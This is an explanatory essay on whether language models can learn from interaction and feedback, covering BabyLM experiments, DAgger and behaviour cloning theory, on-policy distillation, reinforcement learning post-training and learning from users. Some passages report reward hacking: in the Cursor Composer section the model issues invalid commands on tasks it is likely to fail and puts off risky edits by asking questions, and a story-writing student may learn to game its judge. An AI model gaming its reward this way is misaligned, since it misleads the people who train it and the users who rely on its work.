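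The 2025 contest had a track for models that learn through interaction. Three entries that year tested whether conversation or feedback could add anything to pretraining, and their results differed.

In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained models on about 91 million words and then gave them something like schooling. This second stage used replies from telephone conversations, along with questions and answers that Meta's Llama had written about simple encyclopedia articles, and the loss counted only the replies and answers. It gave small gains after further training for particular tasks but no consistent gains when the researchers tested the models directly, although the models had by then processed about a quarter more words. The replies were fixed in advance, so the models did not interact in the sense that matters for children.

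### A teacher that marks stories

Mayer Martins and colleagues gave their model feedback on its own output. They first trained a GPT-2 model, the student, on 90 million words of the BabyLM corpus, going through it up to ten times. The student then completed a story that always began with the same words, ending "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as the teacher and gave the story a score from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The student's reward was:

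R = [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 × L/100] / 1.4 + r

The three scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃, and L is the length of the story, which could not exceed 100 tokens. The last term, r, discourages the student from moving too far from what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a story of 70 tokens gets scores of 2, 2 and 1. Without r, the reward is (0.56 + 0.28)/1.4, or 0.60. A story of the same length with three top scores would get 0.91.

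The student generated about 331,000 stories from prompts totaling less than 1 million words. A student that had processed 90 million words before the feedback began scored better on this measure than one that had processed 500 million words and received no feedback.

The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the corpus contained only 90 million words of text and the 410 million further words were four and a half more passes through the same text. The student also generated about 20 million words during the feedback stage. That stage took 20 hours on one processor, while all of the pretraining took less than 10 processor-hours. The researchers acknowledge that the method reduces the data needed but not the computing power.

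The teacher that gave the rewards also judged the result. A student could therefore do well by learning what Llama scores highly, whether or not people would enjoy the stories. The researchers adjusted the teacher's instructions to match their own judgments and discourage shortcuts, but they say human ratings would strengthen the case. Students with less pretraining tended to earn the length reward by writing longer stories.

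Other tests give a more independent check. After feedback, the student model that had processed 900 million words scored 33.1% on keeping track of where objects end up in a passage, up from 30.3%. Its score on a group of tasks that required further training fell by 0.7 points, and most other results hardly changed. The feedback seems to have improved something related to telling a coherent story without teaching the model much grammar.

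Feedback also did not help a student model that had processed only 20 million words. Its stories got longer, but its scores stayed close to zero. The researchers estimated that a model needs somewhere between 20 million and 50 million words before feedback helps. A model that cannot yet write a story gives the teacher nothing useful to mark. In Rowland's account, by contrast, children interact with people from the start; even a newborn can get a response by crying.

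### Rewards for talking like a child

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small model on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults from CHILDES. They cut the text into groups of three consecutive remarks so that the model would learn how one remark leads to another. They also built a test in which the model had to pick a child's real reply to an adult over a random remark of the same length.

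The researchers then tried to make the model a better conversational partner. In two versions, they trained it to prefer a suitable reply, taken either from a real child or from Llama playing a child, over a random one. In four others, the model answered an adult's remark and received a reward. The reward depended on how many words its answer shared with Llama's, how close the two answers were in meaning, how highly another model, OLMo, rated its answer, or the probability Llama assigned to it.

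| Training | Picks the real reply | Grammar (Zorro) | Tracks objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 64.3% | 65.5% | 30.7% |
| Then prefers real children's replies | 68.4% | 64.8% | 32.7% |
| Then prefers Llama's replies | 64.9% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Then rewarded for Llama's words | 62.0% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| Then rewarded for Llama's meaning | 61.1% | 64.7% | 34.6% |
| Then rewarded by OLMo's rating | 60.6% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
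| Then rewarded by Llama's probability | 63.7% | 63.7% | 34.1% |
| Contest baseline | 58.1% | 77.7% | 28.1% |

The organisers' baseline was trained on the full, more varied BabyLM corpus, so its lead in grammar may be due as much to the amount of text as to the kind of text. The dialogue model was better at choosing replies, which its training had prepared it to do.

All four rewards made the model slightly worse at picking the real reply. Only learning to prefer real children's replies clearly helped, and this involved no interaction because the replies came from transcripts. Three rewards improved object tracking, as Mayer Martins's feedback had, but the fourth nearly halved the score.

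This is weak evidence against the value of interaction, because the rewards were poor substitutes for a parent's response. If a mother asks whether her child wants juice, "yes" and "no" are both good answers, but a reward for matching Llama's single answer favours one of them. Some training runs were also unstable. Padovani and colleagues call the work a pilot study and did not search thoroughly for the best settings.

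Two earlier experiments used rewards that are easier to defend. Stöpler and colleagues had one model summarise a passage and rewarded it if a second model could answer a question from the summary alone. To imitate a mother's "What?", Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for remarks that a parent would probably not need clarified. The first reward changed how the model wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests. The second led the model to produce fewer ungrammatical remarks, with little or no effect on standard grammar tests. Across these studies, models mostly got better at whatever earned the reward.

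### Words without the scene

Padovani and colleagues quote a CHILDES exchange in which a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again. Like a transcript of the "mouses" exchange, it leaves out gaze, objects and timing, so a reader cannot tell whether a cat has left the room or a hand has covered a picture of one.

Children may learn well from speech that makes poor training text because they can also see what is happening. A child who hears "where's the kitty?" again may be looking at a new hiding place, whereas a model gets only the same words. The repetition that Padovani and colleagues blame for weak grammar may help a learner who can see what changes each time. Experiments on text alone cannot test this. Feng and Frank suggest extending the BabyView work to the video and sound, which would at least include what the child could see and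 hear.

Using Llama as a teacher creates a different problem, because Llama's standards come from training on far more text than any parent has read or heard. A student model that needs Llama's help has not really learned from only the amount of language a child hears. Human parents can teach children without this problem because they also learned to talk from a human amount of language.

However, the teacher could pass on only a limited amount of information in the stories experiment. Each story's total score had ten possible values, so it carried at most 3.3 bits. Over 331,200 stories, that comes to about 1.1 million bits, the size of a plain text file of some 23,000 words. The student could learn from the scores which of its stories were better, but little about facts of the world or rules of grammar. This fits the finding that the student needed tens of millions of words before feedback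 helped. The mothers' replies in the babbling experiment were similar to the scores in that they also contained no words.

None of these experiments had a yoked control, in which one student is trained on the stories another student wrote and the scores those stories received. Both students would see the same feedback, but only one would receive it for its own attempts. If the student trained on the other's stories still fell behind, the benefit would have to come from responses to the learner's own behaviour, not from the teacher's knowledge.

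## Imitation from a fixed record and imitation with a responding expert

Robotics researchers have long compared a learner that has only recordings of an expert with one that can also ask the expert about its own attempts. They have worked out when the expert's replies should help.

### Small errors and long tasks

The simplest way to learn from a recording is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

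A learner trained on a fixed record of an expert's behaviour sees only the situations the expert encountered. Once the learner acts for itself, its mistakes take it to situations that aren't in the record. For example, a careful driver's recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the driver was hardly ever there. A learner that drifts towards the edge therefore has little to copy, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

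Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. Its chance of making at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A learner that can never get back on course is off course for about 37 steps on average, compared with about one step for a learner that corrects each error immediately. Over 200 steps, these averages rise to about 114 and two.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can, in the worst case, make as many as T²ε errors over T steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 errors in 100 steps and 40 in 200, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst-case number of errors.

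Their alternative, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), needs an expert who stays available:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner attempts the task.
3. The expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached.
4. The learner retrains on these answers together with all the earlier examples.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the version that performs best.

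In the worst case, DAgger leads to roughly uTε bad steps over T steps. ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert driver needs three steps to get back to the middle of the road, u is about 3, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps leads to about three bad steps. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert cannot recover either, so u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

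Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering. Extra recorded laps did not help the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck at first, but the expert then showed how to get out.

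DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words letter by letter. A program that was always given the correct previous letter during training got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The program also received an image of each letter, so its previous guess was only a small part of its input. When a language model writes a long answer, most of its input may be its own earlier output.

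### When a recording is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can avoid this penalty. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the pretraining loss. They proved that a learner with n demonstrations falls short of the expert's reward by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward possible, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Suppose R is 1 and the learner chooses among 1,000 policies after seeing 1,000 demonstrations. With 95% probability, it loses at most 0.085 of the reward, whether each demonstration lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

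The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they face the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's. A learner that would match 99% of the expert's runs from start to finish therefore disagrees with the expert on only 1% of its own, and it loses at most R on each of those. An error rate of 1% per step still leads to very poor results over 100 steps, but for a given number of demonstrations, the guaranteed limit on that rate is lower when the demonstrations are longer.

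The result has several conditions:

- One of the learner's possible policies must match the expert's exactly.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it needed a separate rule for each step, a longer task would give it more to learn.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step carries its own reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, though not with its square.
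- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert varies, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method of consulting a live expert does better than cloning in every case. In their experiments, a simulated walking figure and an Atari player cloned from recordings did about as well over 500 steps as over 50. A small GPT-2 model that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings, which they attribute to the task becoming harder.

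This is consistent with the kart experiment, where the steering was a simple linear formula applied to the pixels on the screen and could hardly have matched a human driver exactly. A language model is also unlikely to match every human author exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* finds that errors can grow with length again when the learner cannot represent the expert. Better algorithms can reduce this growth, but efficient ones can reduce it only so far.

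Faulty demonstrations are another problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when noise corrupts the expert's recorded actions, the number of recordings needed to match the expert's noise-free performance can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It offers this as an explanation for why developers often get better results when a teacher responds to the learner's own attempts.

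Physical skills can be even harder to clone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary continuously, like the force of a push, cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that analyses like Foster's are poorly suited to continuous control because they require a closer match to the expert than is feasible there. These are worst cases, and Foster's walking figure did well even though its joints move continuously. Still, the results suggest that a child learning to use a harpoon needs practice and correction more than a model choosing from a fixed list of tokens does.

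A live expert can also make the learner's job easier. In one example from Foster and colleagues, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct on the second move. With only recordings, the learner has to master the first move, but a live expert can show the learner how to correct the mistake.

### A teacher that rates the student's own text

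Many developers of language models now use a method like DAgger. In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on text written by a stronger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher rates every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a report from an AI company, credits DAgger as an inspiration and uses this penalty for each token:

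penalty = ln p(student) − ln p(teacher)

The penalty compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to the token the student wrote. If the student gave it 0.50 and the teacher 0.05, the penalty is 2.30. If both gave it 0.50, the penalty is zero. The teacher calculates its probability from everything the student has written so far, including the mistakes.

In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher model heavily penalized the words that began the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from those words. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice seldom reaches. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won, and on-policy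 distillation to having every move graded.

The company cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, who had tried both kinds of further training on a model that had already been through ordinary distillation:

| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
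| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines started with a student that scored 60% on the mathematics test after ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million prompts in all to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure leaves out the compute for generating the teacher's text, because that text already existed.

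These savings are uncertain. The figure of 2 million prompts is an extrapolation, and the cost calculation assumes a larger teacher than the one the company used. The text for ordinary distillation also came from a different teacher, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from rating the student's own attempts.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) is closer to a yoked comparison because it used one teacher and varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. With the kind of penalty Thinking Machines used, the students averaged 55.45% on four multiple-choice tests after training on the teacher's text and 55.46% after training on their own. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which left little room for errors to compound.

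A better teacher does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger teacher from the same family that had slightly higher scores. The student fell back to about its level before the reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost the same effect. They conclude that the student picks up the teacher's reasoning patterns whether or not they are an improvement, and that a teacher helps only if it can do something the student has not already learned.

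They also found that the teacher's ratings become less reliable later in a long answer. DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, but a teacher model may not be able to continue well from confused text that it would never have written. When the student and teacher reason too differently for the method to work, training the student on the teacher's text before the teacher rates the student's text can help. This resembles Patel's order of imitation first and experience later.

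Developers also use the method to combine skills. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from twelve specialist teachers, with one specialist rating each attempt. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), most of the compute went into training the specialists with reinforcement learning. Combining them this way added 5.2% to that compute for two subjects and 8.0% for four.

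*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the idea earlier, in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The student continues passages from the corpus for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore gets feedback from another model, though still not from the people who wrote the passages.

### What the expert knew

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a problem that remains even if the learner imitates its recordings perfectly. An expert has to open one of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, but the recordings show only the expert opening a box and finding the prize. A model trained on them will choose a box at random, then treat that guess as if the expert had made it and predict with certainty that the prize is inside. The real chance is 50%.

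A film of the seal hunt could mislead a learner in the same way. An elder sniffs a breathing hole before deciding to wait there, and the film would show the decision but not the smell. A learner who chose a hole at random and waited as confidently as the elder might never see a seal.

Ortega and colleagues also give an example of repeated choices among what are in effect five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on this expert's records picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats its own pick as the expert's, its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%. In one simulated run of 20 plays, such a model chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times, although machine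 1 was the best.

More recordings or a more powerful model would not remove this bias. The learner has to treat its own actions as interventions and infer nothing about the hidden fact from them until it sees what follows. Ortega and colleagues teach this with a live expert. The learner acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the penalty depends on the probability the learner had given to the expert's action. The procedure resembles DAgger, though DAgger is usually used to prepare a learner for unfamiliar situations. In 2021, the researchers considered teaching this from recordings alone an open problem.

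Writers also know things they leave out of the text, such as their intentions and what they have just seen. When a language model continues its own text, it may treat its own earlier guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. They expect the problem to be small if the text reveals most of what the writer knew.

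### Learning to experiment from records

The expert with the boxes never had to look for the prize, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested what a learner can gain from recordings of an expert who does have to find things out.

In the first experiment, each episode had five variables that affected one another in ways the expert did not know at the start. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. An agent learned to copy the expert by behaviour cloning. In the recordings it learned from, variable D never affected variable E.

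The researchers then let the agent act in new systems where D was on the main path of influence to E, which had not been true in any of the recordings. The agent carried out experiments to find this out, as it had learned to do from the recordings, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

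Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. In a text game, it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change an object's features, then test whether choosing that object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could use the same strategy when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

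Explanations can also reveal what an expert's action leaves unclear. In another experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the object alone which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that predicted explanations about texture chose by texture. This answers part of Ortega's objection, since text often gives people's reasons along with their actions.

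It also partly answers Gopnik's challenge about designing experiments. Lampinen's agents applied a familiar procedure to a new system, which is less than designing an experiment but more than repeating a known result. However, the systems were small, and the expert always carried out a complete set of tests. Scientific papers and debugging accounts contain many real experiments, but with the kinds of gaps Collins described.

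The agents learned the strategy from recordings, but had to run the experiments themselves to learn how a new system worked. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more reliable strategies, and they do not argue that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### DAgger's expert and a child's parent

A parent who answers "want mouses" with "You want the mice?" acts much like DAgger's expert. The child has created the situation, and the parent supplies what an adult would have said in it. Even a plain "What?" can stop a misunderstanding from continuing, much as a quick repair keeps the learner in the 100-step example from spending 37 steps off course. The silent smiles in Goldstein's babbling experiment differ because they rewarded a sound without supplying a better one.

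Another advantage of having an adult present, which Ortega's argument covers, is that the child can ask for information a recording leaves out. A young hunter can ask why the elder walked past one hole and stopped at the next. The young hunter also knows he has not smelled the hole himself, so he is unlikely to mistake his own guess for the elder's choice.

The theory assumes a more helpful expert than most children have. DAgger's expert answers in every situation, whereas the parents in Waller's recordings reformulated only some mistaken plurals. The expert's answer is also an action the learner can perform directly, such as an angle of the steering stick, so the correspondence problem does not arise. The theorems assume that the learner uses every example it gets, so they do not cover keeping a toddler's attention or a child's choice of whom to copy.

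DAgger's expert also doesn't adjust to what the learner is able to do, whereas a parent may accept a toddler's clumsy grip on a spoon because the food still reaches the mouth. Some versions of the theory come closer to this by having the expert rate each possible action, so the learner doesn't have to copy the expert's own choice. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) suggests that such ratings may be especially useful when a student model is much simpler than its teacher, but leaves testing this on language models to future work.

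Finally, a learner in behaviour cloning or DAgger finds out only what the expert would have done, not whether its own action worked. A hunter at a breathing hole can see whether they caught the seal, even when no elder is there.

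## Language models trained on feedback after pretraining

After pretraining, the models behind today's chatbots are trained further on chosen examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. With chosen examples, the model is still imitating fixed text, but ratings and checkable answers let it learn from feedback on its own answers.

### Ratings and right answers

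To train a model on human ratings, developers ask people to compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high predicted ratings more likely. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that the penalty helps keep the model's language fluent and stops it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

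Some tasks need no rater, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is scored against the average reward for the group. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

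Both methods give the model feedback on its own attempts, which pretraining does not. Training on checkable answers also gives those attempts consequences, since faulty code fails its tests even if it looks like an expert's. Ratings are more like the silent smiles in Goldstein's babbling experiment, because they convey someone's reaction to the attempt.

Neither method usually provides a demonstrator who adapts to the learner. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) points out that developers commonly collect people's preferences before the training starts. The raters therefore can't notice what confuses the model and try a simpler explanation. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback, but its teacher is another model that doesn't adjust to the student either.

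### Byrnes's invented figures

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines a request for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much each stage might contribute. He calls the example "somewhat-made-up" and the numbers a guess.

| Stage | Imagined chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% |

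Byrnes concludes that pretraining accounts for nearly all of a model's success. Pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, while everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. That is about 156 doublings for pretraining and 8 for post-training, so pretraining contributes 95% of them. But a mathematician who wants a proof cares how often the model succeeds, and post-training raises that rate from 0.1% to 30%. Even real measurements wouldn't settle which stage matters more, because the answer depends on whether improvement is counted in doublings or in percentage points.

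The order matters because a model with a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of success would never produce a correct proof, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. Byrnes also argues that post-training changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does, though he says this could change if developers greatly expand training on checkable answers.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. This can reveal abilities that a single try would miss, because a model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

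Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first try, but the models they started from solved more when given enough tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 tries at each problem solved about 9% more of them before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised first-try success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 tries. Lucky guesses don't explain the starting model's success, because when researchers read its reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

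Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, a model trained to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its starting model, no matter how many tries each had. In these experiments, models gained new methods by copying and became more reliable through practice, much as the young seal hunter does in Patel's account.

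Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* the same year, arguing that longer reinforcement learning can train a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which mostly agrees with Yue, Liu and colleagues think models fail to gain new abilities only in subjects where pretraining had prepared them well.

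The best recent evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on puzzles with rules for replacing groups of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when it reduced a long string to the correct single letter. During this training, the model began to turn "bae" straight into "a", a valid shortcut that it had never seen in pretraining. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solutions in 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

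Another copy of the model was trained only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. When an attempt reached the right answer despite a bad step, this copy learned the bad step too. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, where bad steps were more common, so it made those steps less likely.

The hardest puzzles were hard mainly because the ordinary solution was longer than the 256 tokens the model could write. The model therefore found quicker ways to use rules it already knew, without discovering any new ones. Finding these quicker ways is still more than Yue's account allows.

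The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by getting better at the individual steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a million tries, but one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in eight. More reliable steps alone can therefore let a model solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

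Reinforcement learning still depends on what a model can already do. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particful film quotation, rewarding them only when they got it right. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so consistently after a slow start, but one that began at about 0.5% never did. With partial credit for coming close, models could learn the quotation even if they had almost never produced it before. A parent gives this kind of partial credit by handing over a banana when a toddler says "nana".

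In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could perform every step of a task and still fail to improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to work. Qu therefore argues that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on what the model can already do.

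Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved its results with both one try and 32. When the model was first trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning only made its existing abilities more reliable. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better in two tries than its starting model did in 16. This is a less demanding test than Yue's, in which the starting models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) declares the question settled in Yue's favour, but it tested one model on only 30 problems.

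### Learning from the people who use a model

Most models stop learning when people start using them. In the 2026 Training Data interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objected that a language model talks to people all day but "the weights never change". If a user points out a mistake, the model can often correct it and avoid repeating it in that conversation. But the correction doesn't change the model, so it may make the same mistake with the next person. A child who learns "mice" from hearing "You want the mice?" can use the word with everyone.

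*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method for training language models on users' corrections, which developers usually discard. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer. Suppose the first unnecessary word had a probability of 0.50 before the model saw the complaint and 0.05 after. Training then makes that word less likely in similar situations, so the model learns to answer with just a yes or no without needing a complaint first.

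The researchers applied this to about 14,000 real conversations. On a test that compares a model's answers with a rival's, one small model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, though it got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Three other models made smaller gains on the same test. However, the users had been talking to older OpenAI models, so their complaints were about another model's answers. Like Goldstein's yoked babies, the models learned from responses to someone else's behaviour. The gains show that people's replies contain useful information, but not that a model benefits from getting replies to its own answers.

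The makers of the programming tool Cursor train their Composer model on users' reactions to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they turn these reactions into rewards and release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

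Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The developers had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed accepts that Cursor's models learn continually, but thinks the method is inefficient. Each update pools the reactions of thousands of users, so no user can teach their own copy something specific. Updating a model on one person's example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks better algorithms can solve it.

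Kongsilp simulated small models that each worked for one user by day and trained at night on attempts that seemed to have gone well. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Models that relied on a separate program to judge the user's reactions sometimes did worse, because the program counted polite thanks as success. With one version of the program, three of five models collapsed after the first night. A better version ignored vague reactions and kept four of five models close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than models that judged themselves.

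In another test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected as training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. A mother who says "yes, those are mice" after her child says "mouses" can mislead the child in a similar way, but unlike the simulated customers, she knows what is in the picture the child is describing.

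### Open problems solved in 2026

Models that combine pretraining with post-training have had great success in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. He describes hundreds of important results from AI that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach. He also reports that OpenAI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize.

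These results are strong evidence that a learner that begins by predicting a fixed record of human writing can later discover things no human had found. Patel attributes much of the success to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and it is hard to see where a model would get those ideas if not from text.

But success after both stages doesn't show that pretraining alone was enough. To show that, someone would have to get the same proofs from a model with no post-training. Yue's results suggest this might take an enormous number of tries, if it is possible at all. For the same reason, the proofs don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. Even if a solution is new to mathematicians, the pretrained model might eventually have found it.

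Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. Sutton pointed out that a system working on a proof already has the rules, because a proof checker such as Lean determines the result of each step. In most of life, a learner has to discover what its actions do. Patel acknowledges that progress has been greatest where answers are easy to check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

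### Sutton and Patel a year later

Sutton sounded more generous in the 2026 interview than he had in his argument with Patel. He called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he put at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He said that learning from others is "extremely important", though he had earlier called cultural learning a small thing. He also expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, so he doesn't object to a learner that starts with knowledge it didn't acquire itself, as long as it keeps learning.

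On imitation, he still argues that hearing a word doesn't tell anyone how to move their mouth to say it. Javed added that even a perfect record of how Sutton's mouth moves when he says "Paris" wouldn't help, because the same movements in Javed's mouth would make a different sound. This goes further than the correspondence problem, because the learner would know exactly what the demonstrator did and still have to practise.

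Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Advances in mathematics were a major reason for the change. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, has checkable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so automated researchers could improve AI very quickly.

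Patel still thinks that today's models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that people master an unfamiliar video game much faster than AI does. His new forecast depends on models that learn unlike children becoming good enough at research to invent a better way to learn, so it doesn't require pretraining to be like childhood.
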